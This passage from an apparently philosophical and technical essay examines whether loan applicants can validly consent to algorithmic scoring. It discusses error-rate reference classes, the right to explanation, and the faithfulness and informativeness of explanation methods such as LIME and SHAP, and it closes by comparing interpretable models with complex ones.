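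| Everyone | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Customers for five years or more | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| Under 30 and customers for five years or more | 500 | 30 | 6% |

She can use these rates to choose between the software and the employee if she also knows how often employees get it wrong. Suppose they wrongly refuse 12% in every group. All four of the software's rates are correct and she belongs to all four groups, but the better choice depends on which rate she uses. She should choose the software based on the rate for everyone, the employee based on the rate for people under 30, and the software again if she also counts her six years as a customer.

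Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer people. If the lender adds that she has just changed jobs, it might be left with eight past applicants, three of whom it wrongly refused. That is an error rate of 38%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. If the lender matches her on all 30 facts, she may be the only member of her group, and the rate can only be 0% or 100%.

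It seems sensible to use the narrowest group that is still large enough to give a stable figure. Here that group's rate is 6%, and the true rate is probably between 4% and 8%, well below the employees' 12%. But the lender chooses which figures to show her. If it wants her to tick the box, it can truthfully quote the 4% and leave out the 15%. An outside body would have to check the choice of groups as well as the arithmetic.

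The lender can also choose which kind of error to report. Suppose 2,000 other applicants would not have repaid, and the software refused 1,200 of them. That makes 2,000 refusals in all, of which 800, or 40%, were mistakes. The 8% and the 40% describe the same 800 people. Before she applies, the 8% is more useful to her because it measures how often the software refuses people who would repay. If the software refuses her, she will care more about the 40%. Both percentages are estimates, because the lender can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them.

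She can't tell from any of these numbers whether to pay off her credit card first or wait until she has been in her new job for longer. She also can't tell why the software does worse with people under 30. The reason may be their short credit histories, or the software may mark down people with certain first names, and the rate could be 15% in either case.

### Self-advocacy and relevant grounds

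Vredenburgh thinks people need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules that govern them, planning to meet those rules, and challenging mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns what he is accused of. She compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., which introduced a scoring model in 2009 to help decide whom to fire. The teachers it dismissed couldn't find anyone to explain why. She argues that people have a right to explanation in institutions they can't realistically avoid, because this right protects their interest in self-advocacy better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden.

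Vredenburgh considers the objection that evidence of unfairness would be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would have complained. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could see what was wrong with using it.

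However, she asks organisations to describe only a model's main rules and the reasons for them, and she says people should have free help from experts. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without learning how the system had produced their own notice.

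To help people plan, Vredenburgh would tell them what generally causes people to repay loans and what rules the lender applies. If the lender has no accurate summary of its rules, the information about causes could mislead the loan applicant, who might work on something that makes people more likely to repay but barely raises her score.

Cordasco and colleagues object that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They argue that explanations useful for self-advocacy must be reliable and open to independent checks, which reduces accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. This objection applies more to a lender looking for what predicts repayment than to a benefits office applying criteria already set by law. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also think a general right is often unnecessary or unfeasible.

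Even if Vredenburgh is right that people have a right to explanation, it doesn't follow that their consent is valid only if they get one. The applicant could validly consent to the assessment and still be owed an explanation when the lender refuses her. Of the abilities Vredenburgh describes, planning is the most relevant when someone consents, because a woman who has just changed jobs might apply later if she knew how much the change would count against her.

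A better reason to accept premise 2 is that people care whether others judge them on relevant grounds. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating donor organs that is simple and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use the case to show that understanding an algorithm can make people trust it less. The case also shows that people who see only outcomes can miss such a rule. If one patient in 200 drives a red sports car, the rule barely changes the overall figures, and nobody would think to calculate a separate rate for those drivers. A similar concern arises in English administrative law. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* explains that knowing a public body's reasons lets people challenge it for relying on irrelevant considerations, and the leading case gives red hair as an example.

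An auditor could discover the sports-car rule by changing the car in otherwise identical files, without understanding the rest of the algorithm. So the patient needs to know which factors affect the decision, or have good reason to believe that no irrelevant ones do, but he doesn't need to understand the whole mechanism.

### Duties of consideration

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) observe that many scholars object to opaque systems, but that no explanation of why transparent ones are morally better is widely accepted. They argue that the wrong lies in violating the duties of consideration that decision-makers owe people, as automated systems sometimes do. Some of these duties are practical and others concern evidence. Under evidence, they discuss accuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence.

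Suppose the applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital, and she attaches a letter from her doctor. The employee would read the letter, but the software can't. On an account like theirs, the lender may wrong her by ignoring evidence it has, and publishing all 400 trees would not fix this. Equally, the lender would not wrong her merely by using a model that is hard to follow, if that model gave proper weight to everything relevant. Opacity still matters because it can prevent the lender from finding out whether it has considered her properly.

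She might be willing to give up this claim for a quick answer, but she can do so validly only if she knows that nobody will read the letter. What the software ignores therefore belongs on the list of material facts, and the lender can state it in one sentence.

### Where premise 2 holds

If premise 2 means that people must know a model's full workings, it is false for almost every decision. It is more plausible if it means that they must know the main grounds for the decision: what counts for or against a person, roughly how much, and what the system leaves out.

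Patients who agree to have software read a scan don't usually need to know what the reading is based on. They want the right diagnosis, and tests can show how often the software provides it for people like them. By contrast, someone who applies for disability benefit is entitled to be assessed on her disability. If she doesn't know what the software counts, she can't tell whether she is agreeing to that assessment. The same applies to dismissal and punishment, where people also need to know the rules to comply with them. Vredenburgh draws a similar line. When the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. She allows more abstract explanations for other benefits, and she thinks the right to explanation doesn't apply when little is at stake.

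It is harder to say whether loan applicants need an explanation before they consent. Lenders can partly check repayment, and an applicant can go to the employee or to another bank. But Vredenburgh notes that US law requires lenders to give their main reasons whenever they turn someone down, and she thinks explanations matter more where people depend on credit to get an education. It seems reasonable that someone applying for a mortgage should know the main grounds for the decision before she consents, while someone buying a washing machine on credit can do without them.

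For serious decisions of this kind, then, a weaker version of premise 2 still holds, which is that the main grounds on which the system decides are a material fact. A short list of those grounds would be enough for the mortgage applicant if it were true of the model that will assess her, but the leaflet's list of "main factors" was not.

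## Faithful explanations of scoring models

The lender can't identify a short list of main grounds by reading the model's 400 trees. Software can now produce such a list in seconds, but checking whether it is faithful to the model is much harder.

### What faithfulness requires

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A lender's statement that an applicant's debts lowered her score is faithful if they did, and unfaithful if the model does not use debts.

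An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A bank manager who expects missed payments to lead to a rejection will readily believe an explanation that mentions them, even if the model ignored them. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) criticizes researchers in explainable AI (XAI) for tailoring explanations to look convincing. It distinguishes justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons. The actual reason may sound absurd, for example that the applicant sent the form after midnight.

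Faithfulness also differs from simplicity and completeness. A printout of all 400 trees is perfectly faithful but not simple, and "your debts lowered your score" may be correct even though it leaves out 29 facts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They aim instead for local fidelity, which means the explanation matches what the model does with applications similar to the one in question. They warn that a fact can matter a great deal locally and very little overall, or the reverse.

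### How the methods explain one score

Suppose the applicant has ticked the consent box, the model has estimated her chance of repaying at 62%, and the lender refuses her because its threshold is 70%. The lender can now use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Three such methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. In their general forms, all three feed the model altered applications and record the scores.

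LIME is Ribeiro and colleagues' method. It builds a local surrogate, a simple formula that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one application:

1. The software makes several thousand copies of her application and changes some of the facts in each at random.
2. It runs every copy through the lender's model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to her real application.
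4. It fits a formula that adds up the effects of a few facts, say five, so that the formula's scores come as close as possible to the model's, above all for the copies with large weights.

The result might be that each extra €1,000 of debt lowers her score by 0.8 points and each extra year in her job raises it by 2. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

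L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model and π is the set of weights. L is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the scores from f and g. Ω penalizes complexity to keep the formula short. The calculation is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues explained predictions from 1,000-tree models in under three seconds each on a laptop, using 5,000 copies.

The answer depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant's own application. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so her score changes in jumps. If the copies are very close to her application, nearly all of them may get 62%, so that nothing seems to matter. If they vary widely, they include people quite unlike her. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling is also a source of uncertainty, so a second run may produce a somewhat different list.

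SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a feature attribution: it gives each fact a share of the responsibility for the score. It starts from the average score of all applicants and asks how the expected score changes as the software learns the facts about her one at a time. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only two facts:

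| What the software knows about her | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Her debts | 74% |
| Her time in the job | 77% |
| Both | 62% |

If the software learns her debts first, they cost her 6 points and her time in the job costs another 12. If it learns about the job first, the job costs 3 and the debts 15. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the debts get −10.5 and the job −7.5, which together account for the drop from 80% to 62%. The general formula is:

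share of fact i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of facts, and S is any group of facts that doesn't include i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of facts in the group. The term v(S) is the expected score given only the facts in S, so the second bracket is how much adding i changes that score. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. With 30 facts there are more than a billion groups, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample.

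The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee show that it is the only way of adding up shares that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the actual score, a missing fact must get no share, and a fact's share must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes more. This is a strong result about how to divide up a score, but the applicant may want to know how much typical debts would have raised hers. According to the table, they would have raised it by 15 points on average, from 62% to 77%, rather than the 10.5 points that her debts' share of −10.5 might suggest.

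SHAP also needs a way to treat a fact as unknown. A common shortcut substitutes other applicants' values and ignores how the facts are related. The model may then score a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in the same job, and the shares SHAP assigns to each fact will partly reflect how the model scores such impossible applicants.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. The software looks for the smallest change to the application that would make the model approve it. Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, for example whether £15,000 more income is a bigger change than two more years in a job. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell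 therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account what they can change.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered application. But as Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs*, someone still chooses which counterfactuals to present, and different ones for the same decision can contradict each other. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she needed €6,000 more income without mentioning that three more months in her job would have been enough. If she then changes jobs to earn the €6,000, her time in the job restarts from zero.

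Before the applicant ticks the consent box, she has no score for these methods to explain. The lender could instead show her explanations of past decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues propose a way to pick a few representative cases to illustrate a whole model, but she would have to guess which past applicant she most resembles.

### Evidence that the methods can mislead

The best-known early test examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to its classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which erased what it had learned, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels, and compared the resulting maps with maps from properly trained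 networks. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

The methods Gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People had found such maps convincing because a traced outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird".

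*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test used specially built pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. So failing the original test doesn't show that a method is useless everywhere. But neither paper gives a reason to trust an explanation because it looks right.

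A lender might also want to deceive applicants. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed that both methods could give innocent-looking explanations for models that discriminated purely by race or gender, including one built on German credit data. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a set of records about American defendants, and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were substantially better at exposing the bias. These combinations help an auditor with access to the model, but a loan applicant sees only the explanation the lender sends her.

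An honest lender has a different problem, because explanation methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them (84%) had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets, checking, for instance, whether two methods picked the same top facts, in the same order and with the same direction of effect.

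The methods often disagreed. They disagreed more about the German credit data, which has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants, than about COMPAS, which has seven facts per person. Disagreement also seemed to increase with the complexity of the model. Both findings suggest that explanations may often conflict for a lender whose model uses 30 facts and 400 trees. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

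Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Suppose a model adds up its facts, and an applicant has exactly average debts. SHAP gives her debts a share of zero, because they don't move her score away from the average. LIME may put debts at the top of its list, because a small change in them would move her score a lot. Both are correct answers to different questions, but a lender that prints either under the heading "main factors" doesn't tell her which question it answers.

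*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, and so reduce, the disagreement between explanation methods when they train a model. This spares the lender an awkward choice between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

More recent work has focused more on how organisations use explanations. Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that technical limits, readers' biases and the organisation's priorities can combine to make an explanation deceptive without anyone intending it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) rejects the choice between explaining a system to its users and accepting an unaccountable black box. It separates the practical task of verifying a system's recommendations from the scientific task of understanding its mechanisms. Verification, like an error rate, would not show the mortgage applicant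 the grounds on which the model might refuse her.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

The lender might hope to settle the matter by testing each explanation for faithfulness. There are many such tests, and Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study which concluded that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Their own paper shows that tests can conflict even when each works exactly as intended. It considers three:

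- Infidelity measures how far the effects that an explanation predicts differ from the changes in the score when someone actually alters the facts. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the facts that the explanation names, replaces the rest with neutral values, and measures how much of the score disappears. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness replaces the named facts, keeps the rest, and again measures how much of the score disappears. Higher is better.

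In their example, four facts together give a decision a score of 20. Suppose the decision is a refusal and the facts are debts, missed payments, income and time in the job. Three explanations each put a different pair at the top:

| Top two facts | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, missed payments | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Missed payments, income | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
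| Income, time in the job | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The one at the top of the table gets all four individual effects exactly right. Replacing the debts alone lowers the score by 12 points, far more than replacing any other single fact. Replacing either income or time in the job lowers it by only 1 or 2 points because each can stand in for the other, but replacing both lowers it by 19.

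Shanklin and colleagues think the word "faithfulness" leaves open what an explanation is claiming. A lender that writes "income and time in the job" could mean that the refusal depended on those facts, that they were enough to produce it, or that they come first in a ranking. Once the lender says which it means, what it is comparing the applicant with, and how it combines the comparisons, the explanation is either accurate or not. They don't conclude that one of the tests is the true one, but propose that whoever picks a test should justify these choices by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

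Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices in which American lenders must state their "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley shares, calculated against an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this applicant should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to show people where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for that choice, but their illustration used a considerably stronger applicant.

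The Shapley method can leave out the facts whose correction would help an applicant most. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either half of the combination would help her more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it. Ranking facts by what each would change on its own can also fail. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two facts is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice.

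The proposal usefully makes the lender state what it means, but more than one test may still be defensible. The proposal also has to be applied separately to consent, because someone choosing between the software and an employee wants to know how the model treats people in her position. A suitable test would therefore check whether the list of main grounds predicts the model's decisions across many applications, including ones like hers. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each examine only one application at a time.

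### Approximations with stated limits

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can admit that these are only approximations but reply that many approximations are useful in science. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between particles but still explains how a gas responds to pressure and heat. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such models, and suggests that simplified models of an opaque system can also lead to objective understanding. If that is right, premise 3 is too strict, because the applicant could understand the lender's model through a simple but slightly false account.

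*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also compares explanations to scientific models, but concludes that researchers on explanation generally did not test their approximations or work out where they hold, as scientists do.

Sullivan asks when a distortion is acceptable. The gas law distorts only what makes almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, and physicists use other equations under other conditions. She contrasts it with the Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution, which simplified the calculation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

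She therefore sets strict tests for an explanation. One is that the simplified account should give the same decision as the model for every input. In a 2019 comparison she cites, the best method came close to 85% agreement, and LIME often did worse. Another is that the decision should stay the same if someone removes the facts the explanation treats as irrelevant. She finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all risk failing as idealisations. She also thinks the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false, whereas most people who receive an explanation of a model know little about machine learning.

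The reply works well for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations suggested that the program was relying on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A developer can check such a hint against the data, and loses little if it is wrong. The loan applicant has to decide based on what the lender tells her, with no way to investigate it.

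An approximation's overall accuracy can mislead an applicant if it is wrong more often about people like her. Suppose the lender tests its list of main factors on 10,000 past applications, and a simple rule that uses only those factors gives the same decision as the full model in 8,500 of them. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,000 had recently changed jobs. The rule matches the model for 8,100 of the other 9,000 (90%), but for only 400 of the job changers (40%). Telling the woman with the new job that the rule is correct for 85% of applicants would be true but misleading.

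Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how faithful an explanation is estimated to be. For consent, the lender should also say where the explanation fails. It could print the list with a note that it is a poor guide for anyone who has changed jobs in the past year. The woman with the new job would know not to rely on the list and could ask for the employee. Someone who has been in her job for years would know that the list is right for about nine in ten people like her and could accept the remaining risk. Unlike the woman with the leaflet, neither would be agreeing because of a false belief.

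This works only if the lender can find the people for whom the list fails and describe them briefly, and if applicants take in the warning. The failures might instead be spread across hundreds of small groups, such as tenants under 30 with two credit cards and less than eight months in their job. The lender could then still report the 85%, but it couldn't tell an applicant in a sentence or two whether the list was true of her.

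## When a model is too complex for a simple accurate explanation

Premise 4 is that for some systems, no explanation is both faithful and simple. As worded, this is false of any scoring system, because the lender can write "we refused your application because your score was 62% and our threshold is 70%". That explanation is simple and correctly reports what produced the refusal, but an applicant who already knows her score learns nothing from it about how the model works.

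The premise fails unless we also require the explanation to be informative, meaning that it tells the reader something about the system's behaviour that the decision alone does not. The premise then becomes that for some systems, no explanation is at once faithful, simple and informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines informativeness mathematically and works out when several common methods meet that definition.

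### What an explanation rules out

The applicant doesn't know which rule the lender's model uses to score applications, but she can narrow it down in three steps:

1. Before she applies, she lists the rules the lender might be using. If she knows only that it uses a decision tree, her list contains every possible decision tree.
2. She learns that her score is 62%, and crosses out every rule that would have given her a different score.
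3. She receives an explanation, such as her SHAP shares, and crosses out every rule for which SHAP would have produced different shares.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation trivial if step 3 removes nothing. One of their examples is a perfectly faithful but useless explanation that only repeats the model's output.

Crossing out a few rules isn't enough to make an explanation informative. Take a random sample of other applications and write down every combination of scores that the rules left after step 2 could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that step 3 makes at least one of these combinations impossible. In symbols:

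Pr( E on S ⊊ P on S ) > 0

S is the sample, P is the set of rules left after step 2, and E is the set left after step 3. "P on S" means all the combinations of scores that rules in P can give the sample. The symbol ⊊ means the set on the left lies inside the one on the right and is smaller.

An uninformative explanation rules out none of the ways the model could score other applications. That matters to the applicant because some of those applications come from people like her, and because she may apply again in two years, when most of her facts will have changed a little. The standard for being informative is also low. An explanation meets it even if it limits the model's scores only for people almost identical to her, so Günther and colleagues regard meeting it as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

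### Simple and complex models

Besides SHAP and counterfactuals, Günther and colleagues study gradient and anchor explanations. A gradient shows, for each fact, how fast the score would change if that fact changed slightly. An anchor is a rule such as "debts above €10,000 and less than a year in the job", together with the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

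For all four, the result depends on how complicated the lender's rule might be:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change gradually |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
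| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

A differentiable function has a definite slope everywhere. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests it can run on one application.

The proofs rely on a complicated model's ability to change sharply within a small region. Suppose a gradient explanation shows that the applicant's score falls steeply as her debts rise. One can take any smooth rule that gives her 62% and bend it in a tiny region around her application until it has exactly that slope, without changing the score of anyone in the sample. The slope therefore rules out no combination of scores for those people. If slopes can change only gradually, the bend has to extend to similar applications, and some combinations of scores become impossible.

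SHAP depends on more than the scores of applicants close to her. Her shares depend on the average score and on the scores of imaginary applicants who have at least one of her exact values, such as her income to the cent. But a deep enough tree can put each person in the sample into a compartment too small to include anyone, real or imaginary, with any of her exact values. The tree can then give the people in the sample any scores and still produce the same shares for her.

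There are two exceptions. A counterfactual is informative about any of these models if it is the closest application to the applicant's own that gets a different decision, because every closer application must then get the same decision as hers. In practice, the software searches for a close one, which may not be the closest. An anchor is always informative if it holds for every application it covers.

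The lender's own model has limited depth. An applicant's score depends on at most six yes-or-no questions in each of its 400 trees, so a single tree with at most 2,400 questions per applicant could give the same scores. An applicant who knows this limit falls in the right-hand column of the table, which classes her SHAP shares as informative. However, the proof applies only when the sample is larger than the number of end points such a tree can have. That number can reach 2^2400, which has more than 700 digits, so no sample could be large enough for the guarantee to help her.

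Günther and colleagues also show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because the definition counts only what an applicant can rule out with certainty. They leave conclusions about what is probable to future research. But people often consent on the basis of what is probable. If the lender published a thousand explanations and debts came first in all of them, an applicant would reasonably conclude that debts probably matter. An explanation can therefore fail this test and still help someone decide.

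### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two models each use only whether an applicant has savings (x1) and whether she has a permanent job (x2), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of all applicants have savings, half have a permanent job, and the two are independent. Model A's score is x1 + x2 − 1. Model B's score is 1 if the two answers match and −1 if they don't.

Both models give a score of 1 to an applicant with savings and a permanent job, and both have an average score of 0. In model A, the first fact SHAP adds raises her expected score from 0 to 0.5, and the second raises it to 1. In model B, the first fact leaves her expected score at 0, because the other answer is equally likely to match it or not, and the second raises it to 1. SHAP averages each fact's contribution over the two possible orders, so each fact gets a share of 0.5 in both models.

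| The applicant has | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and a permanent job | 1 | 1 |
| Only one of them | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | −1 | 1 |

The shares are correct for both models, but an applicant thinking of leaving her job needs to know which model the lender uses. If she left, her score would fall to the average under model A and to the minimum under model B, where she could restore it by spending her savings.

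This example illustrates the theorem about SHAP but doesn't prove it. There are so few possible models here that the shares rule some out. For instance, if the model had used only savings, her shares would have been 1 and 0. The theorem concerns much richer sets of models, where the shares don't rule out any combination of scores for a random sample.

Model B also has a faithful, simple and informative explanation: it gives a high score to people whose two answers match. SHAP's failure to distinguish two models therefore doesn't show that either lacks a simple explanation. Günther and colleagues' theorems are about particular methods, so they can't establish premise 4 on their own.

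### Predicting the effect of a change

An applicant often wants to know whether changing a fact would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, which the user makes by looking at the shares. Specificity is how reliably she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is how reliably she rejects it when the second is true. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5.

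The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the score and the average, and if the model simply adds up separate effects, each fact's share must depend on that fact alone. SHAP has both properties. If the model could be any of a moderately rich set, which includes ordinary neural networks, then for any such method:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

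A coin toss already achieves equality, so in the worst case the user does no better with the explanation than without it.

Explanations might be more reliable for real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and on three collections of images. They compared what they inferred from the shares with what happened when they moved each fact up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The researchers also found no way to know in advance whether a method would suit a given task without knowing a good deal about the model.

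*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated facts. Such correlations are common in lending, where people with higher incomes also tend to have more savings.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They calculate that for ten facts, and a model whose score can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which changing the facts by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. Testing a single fact takes far fewer runs. If a woman has just changed jobs, the lender could therefore rerun her application with a different start date and tell her what her score would have been if she had stayed. The answer would be short and exact, but it would not tell her how a new job affects other people's scores. The number of runs also grows exponentially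 with the number of facts that change together.

### How short a complete explanation can be

Other theorems cover every possible explanation, but they assume that an explanation must reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Any explanation shorter than that program must differ from the model for at least one input. This is true almost by definition, because an explanation that never differed would itself be a shorter program with the same outputs.

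The lender's 400 trees contain up to 25,200 questions. If the questions follow no pattern, it takes about 124,000 bits just to record which of the 30 facts each one is about. Half a page of text holds roughly 12,000 bits, so a half-page notice can't reproduce such a model completely. But the notice might be wrong only about applications that nobody will ever make, and Rao's result sets no minimum on how many applications it must get wrong.

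Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take the model's performance into account. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that:

average surprise + length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

A good model gives the right output a high probability, so its surprise is low. If the right outputs are long and intricate, as essays and pictures are, a good model can't have an explanation that is both complete and short. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Their theorem supports this for chatbots and image generators, but not for lending. The right output for a loan application is "will repay" or "won't repay", which has almost no complexity once the application is given, so any explanation, however short, satisfies the inequality.

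For yes-or-no decisions, it is more relevant to ask how large a decision tree must be to imitate the model. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that there are only three possibilities when the tree's questions come from a suitably simple set. Some rules can't be imitated closely, such as a circle when the questions can only draw vertical lines. Others can be imitated as closely as one likes, but with no general limit on how deep the tree has to be. For the rest, one fixed depth is enough for any degree of accuracy and any population. The lender's model belongs to this last group because a tree of depth 2,400 reproduces it exactly, but the theorem doesn't make that tree any smaller.

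Premise 4 is true of some conceivable systems. Suppose the 30 facts were all yes-or-no answers, which allows about a billion different applications, and the lender tossed a coin for each one and wrote the results in a table. Half-page rules are so few compared with possible tables that almost certainly none would match even 51% of the entries. But no lender would use such a table, because it doesn't predict repayment. A model that does predict repayment must have picked up some regularities, and the only way to find out whether they can be described in half a page is to examine that model.

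### Using a simpler model

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should avoid the problem by using interpretable models, whose own rules can serve as the explanation. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as income or age.

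Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether American defendants will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. Fewer factors also mean fewer chances for mistakes. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. She thinks companies keep selling complicated models partly because they could hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

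Interpretability can also improve a model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could see how the models worked, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

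Recent comparisons mostly support her about tables of data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. One was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each fact and a separate map for some pairs of facts. Two others, LightGBM and XGBoost, combine many trees, as the lender does. The measure was the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who repaid, above a random negative one:

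| Method | All 40 datasets | 24 real-world datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| LightGBM | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| XGBoost | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Three methods more compact than LightGBM scored between 89.8% and 90.0% on the real-world data. A lender that switched from LightGBM to one of them would rank about one more pair in every hundred in the wrong order.

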